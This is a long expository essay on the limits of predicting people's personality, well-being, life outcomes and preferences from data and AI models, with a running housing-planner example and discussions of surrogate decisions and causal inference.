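The best-known early test is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). Its 58,466 American volunteers shared their Facebook Likes (the pages and posts they had publicly approved of) and took psychological tests. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They condensed the columns into 100 dimensions that summarized which Likes tended to go together, and used these to predict the test scores. To test the predictions, they divided the volunteers into ten groups and predicted each group's scores with a model fitted to the other nine.

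The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness to experience and 0.40 for extraversion, but only 0.17 for life satisfaction. The predictions therefore accounted for about 18, 16 and 3 per cent of the variation in scores. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that satisfaction scores change with people's moods, while Likes build up over years. The model also had far less data on life satisfaction, since only 2,340 volunteers took that test, compared with more than 54,000 for the personality test. Likes also record people's tastes, so liking Salvador Dalí more or less shows that someone is open to unusual art, but not whether her life is going well.

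When people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, so Likes predicted a person's score nearly as well as an earlier score would have. But the earlier score is itself noisy, so this doesn't mean that Likes contained almost everything there was to know about openness. A model given people's stable openness could have reached a correlation of √0.50, or about 0.71, with their test scores. Likes explained 37 per cent of the stable variation.

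*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a model of this kind with people who knew the volunteers. The model's ratings correlated with the volunteers' own ratings at 0.56, while ratings by their Facebook friends did so at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed 10 Likes to do better than a colleague, 70 to do better than a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

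This is some evidence against the access claim as it applies to "those close by", because most of Ana's relatives would apparently judge her less accurately than a program using a record of what she had clicked on. The comparison somewhat favoured the program, however, because it had learned from thousands of other people's answers how Likes were related to scores on this questionnaire. The friends had no such training, and they gave their judgements on a form of only ten items, which is a crude way to record what someone knows about a friend.

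The study measured accuracy by agreement with the volunteers' own answers, so it gives no reason to think that the model could describe them better than they could describe themselves. Kosinski and colleagues used the same measure for personality and life satisfaction. With this measure, an accurate prediction would count as an error if the person had misjudged her own character.

Youyou and colleagues also tested how well the personality ratings predicted other facts, such as drug use, political attitudes and physical health. For some of these, the computer's ratings were better predictors than the volunteers' own ratings. But the volunteers knew whether they took drugs, so this doesn't mean the computer's predictions were more accurate than the answers the volunteers could have given themselves.

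### What people write and say

Later research on digital footprints has mostly found correlations of a similar size. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis in which the average correlations for the five main personality traits ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

Language models could make such predictions without a separate training set of people who had taken the test. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score people's personalities from their Facebook posts. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that the models' scores correlated with the users' own at 0.29 to 0.33. It also describes a study by Piastra and Catellani that found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 from written text. In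 that study, the model's confidence ratings were a poor guide to whether its judgements were right, so using only the confident predictions would help little.

Newer tests have used text in which people say more about themselves. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) used recordings of people saying whatever came to mind and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched people's self-ratings at least about as well as ratings by friends and family usually do. University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the scores also predicted people's emotions and stress, and whether they had sought mental health treatment. People evidently reveal a good deal about themselves even when they aren't describing themselves. This weakens one argument from the tacitness claim to the transfer claim, because Ana could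 convey things in ordinary talk that she would struggle to state if asked.

Training on people's test scores still seems to help. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that models' predictions matched people's own scores better the more closely researchers had adapted the models to the task, and that general-purpose models without this training did worst. The best method therefore requires a large group of people to fill in the questionnaire first.

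Happiness has been much harder to predict than personality. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, published in 2026, used older methods that count kinds of words and find common topics in people's social media posts. It compared the results with predictions from age, gender, income and education. These are the correlations with people's own scores:

| Information used | Happiness | Meaning in life | Psychological richness |
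|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, income and education | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Kinds of words | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Kinds of words and topics | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| All of these | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The posts helped most with predicting psychological richness, which is roughly how varied and interesting a person finds her life. They added very little to predictions of happiness when a person's income and education were already known, and the best of those predictions explained only 7 per cent of the variation in happiness. As of late 2026, a language model can judge someone's personality from a few minutes of her talk about as well as a friend can, but the evidence that happiness can be predicted from ordinary posts is much weaker.

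### Mood from phones, watches and diaries

Mood changes from day to day, so a single questionnaire captures little of it. A phone can record where its owner goes, how much she moves and when she uses the screen, and a smartwatch can record her pulse and estimate how long she slept. To predict mood from these records, researchers ask people to rate their feelings regularly for several weeks and fit a model that links each rating to the readings from around the same time.

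The accuracy researchers find depends heavily on how they divide the data into training and test sets. Suppose 100 people wear a watch for 30 days, and the researchers set aside a random fifth of all the days for the test. Nearly everyone then has days in both sets, so the model can learn to identify a person by their resting pulse and the hour they get up, and predict their usual mood. If differences between people's usual moods make up 60 per cent of the variation in the ratings, this alone gives an R² of about 0.60, even if the model has learned nothing about what makes a day good or bad. The accuracy may disappear when the researchers test the model on new people, whose usual moods were not in the training data.

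A model can also fail on the same person later. One fitted in spring might link Ana's late bedtimes to misery. If she then starts working nights, she will go to bed late every day, and the model will predict misery all summer, however she feels. To see whether a planner could rely on such a model, researchers have to test it on people and months left entirely out of the fitting data. They also have to check whether it can distinguish one person's good days from her bad ones.

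Some of the best recent evidence on daily changes comes from spoken diaries. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026), language models rated symptoms of mental illness from short diaries. Their ratings correlated with people's own reports at 0.42 on average, close to the 0.43 to 0.45 that earlier research found between people's own reports and ratings by those who know them, including friends, relatives and clinicians. The models' ratings also tracked changes from day to day, and their ratings of each kind of symptom matched people's reports of that symptom better than their reports of others.

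A planner could use this method on far more people than a clinician could see. But it works only if people agree to talk about their day, so the planner would still have to ask them. A tenant who suspected that the office would use her diary to decide where she lived might also describe her days differently.

### Life satisfaction from large surveys

Oparina and colleagues tested how well the information in ordinary social surveys predicts life satisfaction, using data on more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They started with the variables researchers normally use, such as age, income, health, marital status and work. Then they added everything else in each survey except questions about mental health and direct questions about well-being, which gave them 67 variables in the American survey and about 450 in each of the other two. They fitted models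 to 80 per cent of the people and tested the models on the rest.

The table gives the R² for the usual linear method and for gradient boosting, the most accurate of the machine-learning methods they tried.

| Survey | Usual facts, linear | Usual facts, boosting | All variables, linear | All variables, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| United Kingdom | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
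| United States | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Adding more questions improved the predictions much more than using a better algorithm, which helped only a little. Given the ceiling of 0.59, the best models explained about 41 to 54 per cent of the variation that any model could have explained. The German figure is still below the 0.39 that the planner needed in the savings example, though that threshold concerned what was best for people rather than how satisfied they were.

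The added variables that mattered most included people's personality traits, the quality of their relationships and their view of the local area. In Britain, two of the three best predictors were whether people worried a great deal and whether they felt very relaxed. A planner can't look these up in tax records and people had to tell an interviewer, so much of the gain in accuracy came from what they knew about themselves. This is evidence against the transfer claim, since the knowledge reached the researchers, but it hardly shows that a planner can do without people's own reports.

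These models are more useful for groups than for individuals. When R² is 0.32 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical error for one person is about 1.65 points. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the typical error for the average of 1,000 people is about 0.05 points. The housing office might therefore predict a district's average satisfaction quite accurately and still be badly wrong about Ana.

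Some published figures look much better than these. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports an accuracy of 93.8 per cent. But its model sorts people into categories, and high accuracy is easy to achieve when most people belong to the same one. The paper also reports a macro F1 score of 73 per cent, a measure that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that 70 people in 1,000 are dissatisfied, and that a model labels 52 people dissatisfied, 30 of them correctly. It has wrongly labelled 22 people and missed 40 of the 70 who are dissatisfied, yet its accuracy is 93.8 per cent and its macro F1 score is 73 per cent. Labelling everyone satisfied would be 93 per cent accurate.

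Language models can also estimate life satisfaction from a list of facts about a person. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* compared such estimates with the real answers of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models correctly predicted lower satisfaction for people who were unemployed or in poor health. But they gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt, even though feeling free was strongly related to satisfaction in the real answers. If feeling free does contribute to people's satisfaction, a planner who trusted the models would underestimate how much making decisions for people lowers their satisfaction.

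### What will happen to a person

Ana's satisfaction after a move would depend on later events, such as whether she kept her job or fell ill. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how well researchers could predict such events and outcomes. They used an American study that had followed thousands of children, many with unmarried parents, from birth. In their Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, mostly collected before the child was ten. The teams also saw how half the families were doing when the child was 15, and had to predict the same outcomes for the others.

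The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for the child's school grades and for material hardship. For the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job, the best R² was about 0.05. A simple formula with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one earlier measure of the outcome, did nearly as well. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They tended to be wrong about the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes, which are the kind of families a housing office would want to find before they were evicted.

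Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, argue that more detailed data make better predictions possible. Their model, life2vec, used Danish government records on about six million people from 2008 to 2015. The researchers turned each job, salary payment, diagnosis or change of address into a kind of short sentence, so that a life became a long text. They hid some of the words and trained the model to fill them in, much as language models are trained. They then trained it further to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. It scored 0.41, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, which was 11 per cent better than the other methods they tried.

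Savcisens and colleagues also used life2vec to predict how people would answer four personality questions. The model did better than chance, but it clearly beat a simpler neural network only on the questions about speaking for a group and preferring sociable work. The other two questions, whether people were reasonably satisfied with themselves and whether they felt cheerful on most days, were closer to well-being. On these, life2vec's small lead could have been luck, even though it had unusually detailed records.

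In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer people because they started with a language model that already contained general knowledge, such as the fact that apprenticeships lead to certificates. They trained it further on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans, cut each history off at a random point and had the model predict what came next. It predicted the right kind of event 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the best standard method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.0 per cent.

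That is a large improvement in timing. But some events are easy to predict. For example, the next event after starting military service is nearly always finishing it. Even so, the model got the event or the age wrong almost two times in three. When the next event was a death, the model predicted a death 29.8 per cent of the time.

Why so much remains unpredictable is the subject of Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They interviewed 40 of the families from the American study and separated two sources of error. Let Y be a child's grades, X everything in the data about that child, and f(X) the model's prediction. Then the expected squared error is

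E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term on the right is the variation in grades among children who look identical in the data. No method can reduce it without different data. The second is the model's error in estimating the average grade of such children, which a better method or more examples could reduce.

The interviews suggest several reasons why children who look alike in the data have different outcomes. One girl, Bella, had a happy childhood, but later her father died suddenly, her mother became depressed and Bella dropped out of school. The table shows three other children, with grades on a scale from 1 to 4.

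| Child | Predicted grade | Reported grade | What the interviews suggest | Who might have known when the child was nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes in the basement that term and played video games | Nobody |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents helped | Her family and the neighbour |
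| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought, and the survey's lowest answer was "not very close" | Hennessey, at least in part |

These explanations come from hindsight, and people can usually find a reason for an outcome once they know it. Lundberg and colleagues reduced this risk by not telling the main interviewer the child's grades or the model's prediction, but the families knew the grades.

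If the explanations are right, only some of the failures support the critics of planning. Nobody could have told a planner that Bella's father would die, so the planner's ignorance of it is no reason to think her family could have predicted her grades better. The Challenge compared the models with a simple formula, not with the families' own forecasts. Lola's case is closer to what the critics have in mind, because people nearby knew something important that was missing from the 12,942 variables. But that knowledge was not tacit, since a survey could have asked who got her ready for school.

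No survey could ask about everything of this kind. Another child in the interviews, for example, had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement. Also, the more a planner records about each child, the fewer similar children he can find. The teams had only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had just two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

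## Inferring what a person wants from choices and words

To predict which of two flats Ana would take, the housing office needs a preference model, a statistical model that predicts what a person would choose or approve. The office cannot infer her choice from a forecast of how satisfied she will be next year.

Suppose the office shows Ana 200 pairs of flats. In half the pairs, the flats differ only in rent, by £50 a month, and she picks the cheaper one 62 times out of 100. In the other half, the dearer flat is also on a street with shops, and she picks it 73 times out of 100. A common model assumes that each flat has some value for her, and that she picks flat A over flat B with probability

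P(A) = e^(value of A) ÷ (e^(value of A) + e^(value of B))

Under this formula, the difference in value is the logarithm of the odds. Since ln(62/38) is about 0.5, saving £50 a month is worth 0.5 to her. Since ln(73/27) is about 1, the shops are worth 1 more than the £50 a month they cost. Their total value is therefore 1.5, or £150 a month. When flats differ in many ways, a computer searches for the values that make her choices most probable. If she gives ratings instead, it searches for the values that best fit those ratings, much as other models predict questionnaire scores.

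The formula describes someone who usually picks what is better for her by her own standards, errs at random, and makes small mistakes more often than large ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object that people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. If Ana always overrates flats with sunny photographs, anyone who applies the formula to her choices will mistake that error for a preference.

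### Scrolling until midnight

Suppose that Ana watches short videos on her phone until midnight nine nights out of ten, although she gets up at six. By the formula, videos beat sleep by ln 9, or about 2.2. Her sister thinks that Ana wants to sleep and can't put the phone down. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone cannot settle which of them is right. They treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a decision process that turns the goal into acts, and an observer sees only the acts. Each of these explanations fits what Ana does:

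| What Ana wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Videos more than sleep | She does what she wants most |
| Sleep more than videos | She gives in to whatever is in front of her |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine |
| To avoid videos above all | She always does the opposite of what she wants |

Observing more of a person's behaviour does not help identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, any goal fits the behaviour, because one can pair it with a decision process that ignores goals and produces those acts.

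Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write the explanation out, and find that this favours the silly ones. A program that already describes Ana's behaviour needs only a few more instructions to add that she wants nothing. Her sister's explanation is probably longer, they conjecture, because it has to specify how strong Ana's weakness for videos is and when it overcomes her. They also prove that reversing both the goal and the decision process hardly changes the length, so we cannot even use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its opposite.

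In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his were stronger. She stays in. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same move.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. They infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. Two such assumptions would help a great deal in working out what Ana wants. The first is that people rarely pursue the opposite of what they want, and the second is that what someone arranges when she is calm reveals her goals better than what she does when she is tired. If Ana leaves her phone in the kitchen on Sunday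 nights, that is evidence that she wants to sleep, but only given the second assumption.

The result means that planners can't learn what people want just by observing more of their behaviour. They may still be able to learn it by borrowing these assumptions, but people disagree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. Someone who regrets a lifetime of early nights might reject the assumption about calm arrangements. Ana's sister needs such assumptions as much as the housing office does, so the result is no reason to think that people close to Ana are better placed to learn what she wants.

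### When longer visits are worse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, build a model on something like the second assumption. They give each user of an online platform a thoughtful self and an impulsive self, and treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the real ones. The platform in their model tries to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping he would take it away, although refilling a bowl of salad would have been kind.

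In the model, a video is worth v on average to Ana's thoughtful self while she is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each video, she is still interested with probability q. With probability p, the video is so "moreish" that her impulsive self starts the next one before her thoughtful self can object. On average, if she visits at all,

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

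net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wanted to watch, and the second covers those she watched because she couldn't stop. With invented values of 1.5 for v and 1 for W, the model gives these results:

| Content | q | p | Videos per visit | Net value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
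| Harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Harder again | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The platform cannot distinguish the second row from the third, because Ana watches 13 videos in both. If it keeps whatever lengthens her visits, it will end up near the fourth row, where those visits are worth almost nothing to her. If it goes one step further, she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts. A browser plug-in that worked only for Ana would make the same mistake if it learned from her activity alone.

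In the model, visits can get both longer and better for a while if videos become more valuable as well as harder to stop watching. Experiments are needed to find out how often visit length and value fail to rise together.

### What people click on and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 American Twitter users. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

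Overall, users liked Twitter's selection slightly better than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets also sounded much angrier, by 0.75. Twitter's tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So engagement was a passable guide to what people said they wanted in general and a misleading one for politics, though neither difference in preference is large.

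Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own answers. This reduced the anger but also removed many tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side remained about as common as before. The new list might be worse for a user who wants to understand her opponents, even though it follows her answers. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because the re-ranking drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement.

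### Simulating people from interviews

A planner could instead let people talk at length and use what they say to predict their answers to other questions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, beginning with their life stories. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for money. In the study's latest version, the researchers gave each transcript to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer as that person would. They compared its answers with the person's own on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, excluding any that the interview had already asked.

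| Basis for the answer | Matches with the person's answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The same, using a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

Researchers sometimes divide a simulation's score by how consistently people repeat their own answers. An earlier version of the study reported 85 per cent on this measure, and the simulation now reaches 92 per cent using interview and survey answers together. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent, so it is more informative to say that the simulation closed two thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency.

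Much of this knowledge was easy to transfer. Park and colleagues estimated that the interviews directly answered about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-pointed summaries, accuracy fell only to 68.7 per cent, so the model relied mainly on what people reported and very little on their wording.

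The interviews did not help the simulations predict people's choices in games, such as how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.27 when the simulations used demographic facts and by 0.29 when they used all the information they had. Guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own later choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show how people see themselves without showing how they act when something is at stake.

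A wider range of tests gave weaker results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models given one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking and economic choices. It compared the twins' answers with those of the people they modelled on 164 outcomes, in 19 new studies on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. The average correlation was only 0.20, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation. Twins given only demographic facts reached 0.145. On a measure of how close each twin's answer was to the person's, the full twins scored 74.8 per cent, the demographic twins 74.6 per cent and random answers 62.9 per cent.

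Peng and colleagues calculated each correlation across people, one question at a time. This tests whether twins rate a garden higher when their tenants want one more than other tenants do. A high correlation across questions for one person is much easier to get, because any twin can predict that Ana prefers a dry flat to a damp one and a low rent to a high one.

It is hard to say why Park and colleagues' simulations did better, because the studies used different models, data and questions. Theirs did capture individuals to some extent, since those built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time. The failure on the games suggests that accuracy depends a good deal on the questions. People had talked for two hours about their families and beliefs, so a model could more easily answer questions about those than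 predict how they would divide money.

A twin can also match most of Ana's answers and still miss what matters most to her. Suppose the office asks twenty questions about flats, and her twin gets nineteen right but wrongly answers that she could manage without her neighbours. It is 95 per cent accurate, and it recommends the move. Another twin gets only twelve right, including the one about the neighbours, and advises her to stay. An accuracy score counts every question equally, while Ana may care more about one of them than about all the rest. Choosing between pairs of flats made her weigh one thing against another, but only things that somebody at the office had thought to include.

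### Patients who cannot speak

Doctors sometimes have to act on a guess about what a person would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she has hardly recovered, and a tube keeps her alive. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to go on living. In most American states, doctors in such cases turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who has to choose as the patient would have chosen.

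Researchers test how well surrogates predict a patient's wishes by describing an imaginary illness to people who can still decide for themselves, asking what treatment they would want, and separately asking their surrogates to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

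Studies disagree about whether discussing a patient's wishes makes surrogates more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review in which median agreement was 71 per cent, covers a 1994 study that found surrogates were more accurate if they had had such discussions. But *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, cites evidence that these discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, which would mean that surrogates become more confident without becoming more accurate.

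Even a high score may reflect no knowledge of the particular patient. In a separate study of stroke decisions, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates correctly predicted 96 per cent of the time whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5 per cent of patients wanted it, and 97.5 per cent of surrogates predicted that they would. If surrogates had matched their predictions to patients at random, they would have agreed in

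0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951

of cases, or 95.1 per cent. A statistic called kappa gives the share of the remaining room for agreement that people actually achieve:

κ = (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A surrogate who said yes for everybody would have been right more often than the relatives were.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), by the same team as the 2006 review, tested a rule of this kind, based on opinion polls and no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that people want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise do not. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and the surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent. The cases were imaginary, and easier than those in the full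 review. Still, this is strong evidence against the access claim for "those close by", because a husband or daughter knows a great deal about the patient that the polls leave out, and their predictions were no better than the rule's.

These findings led researchers to propose a patient preference predictor, which would use the stated wishes of people of similar age, sex and background to estimate what a patient wants. Critics objected that a patient deserves a decision based on her own values rather than those of people like her. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model further trained on what the patient had written or chosen, such as emails, medical records, or answers to questions about treatment. For S, it might predict that she would want to continue even if most women like her would not.

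The nearest thing to a test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its three models used demographic facts, the kind of data found in medical records, and richer information about the person's preferences. All three were better than the person's own partner at predicting whether the person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. The models predicted answers to one survey question, and no doctor used the predictions to treat anybody. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

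They also concede that nobody can fully check such a prediction. A patient who dies can't say whether the doctors chose correctly, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. Researchers can only compare predictors on people who can still answer, and those answers may not last. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life wishes unpredictably, which limits how accurate any relative, model or written instruction can be.

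Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalized predictor faces a dilemma. If the patient's emails and records show what she wanted, the family should read them, because training a model on them loses when she said something, to whom, and whether she was joking. If the emails and records don't show what she wanted, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people while still sounding like her. Marchegiani prefers a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word.

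The dilemma leaves out cases where the evidence is indirect. Park and colleagues' simulations improved partly by inferring answers that people had never given. Marchegiani could object that such inferences rely on what is true of people in general, but a sister does the same when she infers from Ana's hatred of fuss that Ana would refuse a ventilator. The more serious worry is that a grieving family could not tell a prediction based on the patient's own words from a plausible guess. The search tool avoids this problem, but it finds only what the patient put into words, so it would miss tacit preferences.

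Other critics want AI to help people write instructions while they still can. In one version, which Earp and colleagues welcome, the predictor drafts the instructions and the person corrects them. This seems the most promising use, because it tests the model against the one person who can say it is wrong. Relatives may also accept a predictor, within limits. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea but wanted to decide how to use it. The other five would not use one, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

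### The values behind preferences

Those five surrogates raise a doubt about whether preferences are the right target. Much work in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values, assumes that a system should satisfy a person's preferences as far as possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a similar doubt, arguing that preferences shouldn't be treated as basic because they come from people's values.

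Ana turned down four flats on streets without shops, and the clerk concluded that she wants shops. But she may value the people she meets while shopping. Both explanations fit all four refusals, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether she would like a flat beside a large supermarket where nobody talks. A model of her preferences can predict her choices well as long as shops and company go together, and fail when a street has one without the other.

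A defender of preferences can reply that the model only needs more of them. If the office offers Ana the flat by the supermarket and she refuses, it learns that shops were not her reason. But somebody has to suspect the real reason before thinking of that test, and if Ana can explain it, asking her would be quicker.

Another reply is that a planner who aims at people's values, rather than their preferences, can more easily substitute his own. The officer might decide that Ana values company, point out that the new estate has a community centre, and move her against her will. Her refusal to move is much harder to reinterpret than her values. So it seems reasonable to use her values to work out what to offer her, and to let her accept or refuse it according to her preferences.

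But a planner can also shape people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a system, so a system that only satisfies expressed preferences may be getting people to want what it offers. After a year of watching compelling videos on an app, Ana might sincerely say that she wants more of them. Her answers would match her clicks, so a researcher who compared the two would find no discrepancy. He could look up what she said before she had the app, but he would still have to decide whether to believe her earlier or later answers.

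## From predicting a person to knowing what would help

Even if the housing office could predict every tenant's life satisfaction a year ahead without error, it would not know whether Ana should move. It would know only how she will fare given the choice she is actually going to make. To advise her, it also needs to know how she would fare if she made the other choice.

A factor can predict satisfaction well without causing it. In the British survey, feeling relaxed was among the best predictors. But people may feel relaxed because their lives are going well, in which case teaching someone to relax might do little to improve their life.

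### Two outcomes and one record

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a cause on one person as the difference between the outcome she would have with it and the outcome she would have without it. The table gives invented figures for how Ana and two other tenants would rate their lives out of ten a year from now.

| Tenant | Rating if she or he stays | Rating if she or he moves | Effect of moving | What the office records |
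|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 | −2 | 7 (stayed) |
| Ben | 4 | 7 | +3 | 7 (moved) |
| Carla | 4 | 6 | +2 | 6 (moved) |
| Average | 5 | 6 | +1 | |

Moving raises these tenants' ratings by one point on average but would lower Ana's by two. The office cannot observe this because nobody both stays and moves. A model that predicted the recorded ratings of 7, 7 and 6 would be perfectly accurate, but those ratings would be the same if Ana's unseen rating were 9 instead of 5. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. According to the textbook section *Problem of causal inference*, at least half of the information needed to calculate effects on individuals is always missing. A longer questionnaire would not supply it, because Ana can only answer questions about the life she has led.

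The records can also mislead the office about the average effect of moving. The two tenants who moved have an average rating of 6.5, and the one who stayed has a 7, so moving looks slightly harmful. If the office randomly assigned many tenants to move or stay, the two groups would start out alike, and comparing them would show the true average gain of one point.

But even a very large trial would not show whether moving had harmed anyone. With thousands of tenants like these three, a third of those who stayed would rate their lives at 7 and the rest at 4, while equal numbers of movers would give ratings of 5, 6 and 7. The office would get these results if moving lowered the tenants at 7 to 5 and raised those at 4 to 6 or 7. It would get the same results if moving raised the tenants at 4 to 5 or 6 and left those at 7 where they were, so that nobody was harmed. The office could learn more by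 splitting the results, for example by how often tenants see their neighbours. If moving harmed the most sociable tenants on average, that would be a reason to expect it to harm Ana, though she might still be an exception.

### How much people differ

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, give an example of how advice based on group results can go wrong. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice. Someone who knew only this group result might tell a typist to type faster to reduce her mistakes, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up.

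To find out how common such differences are, Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six studies that had measured the same people many times. In one, 78 adults, some with anxiety or depression, rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. Across people, worry and depressed mood correlated at 0.71 on average. Within each person over time, the average correlation was only 0.40, and individual correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. The correlation between fear and avoidance varied in a similar way. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* notes that a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

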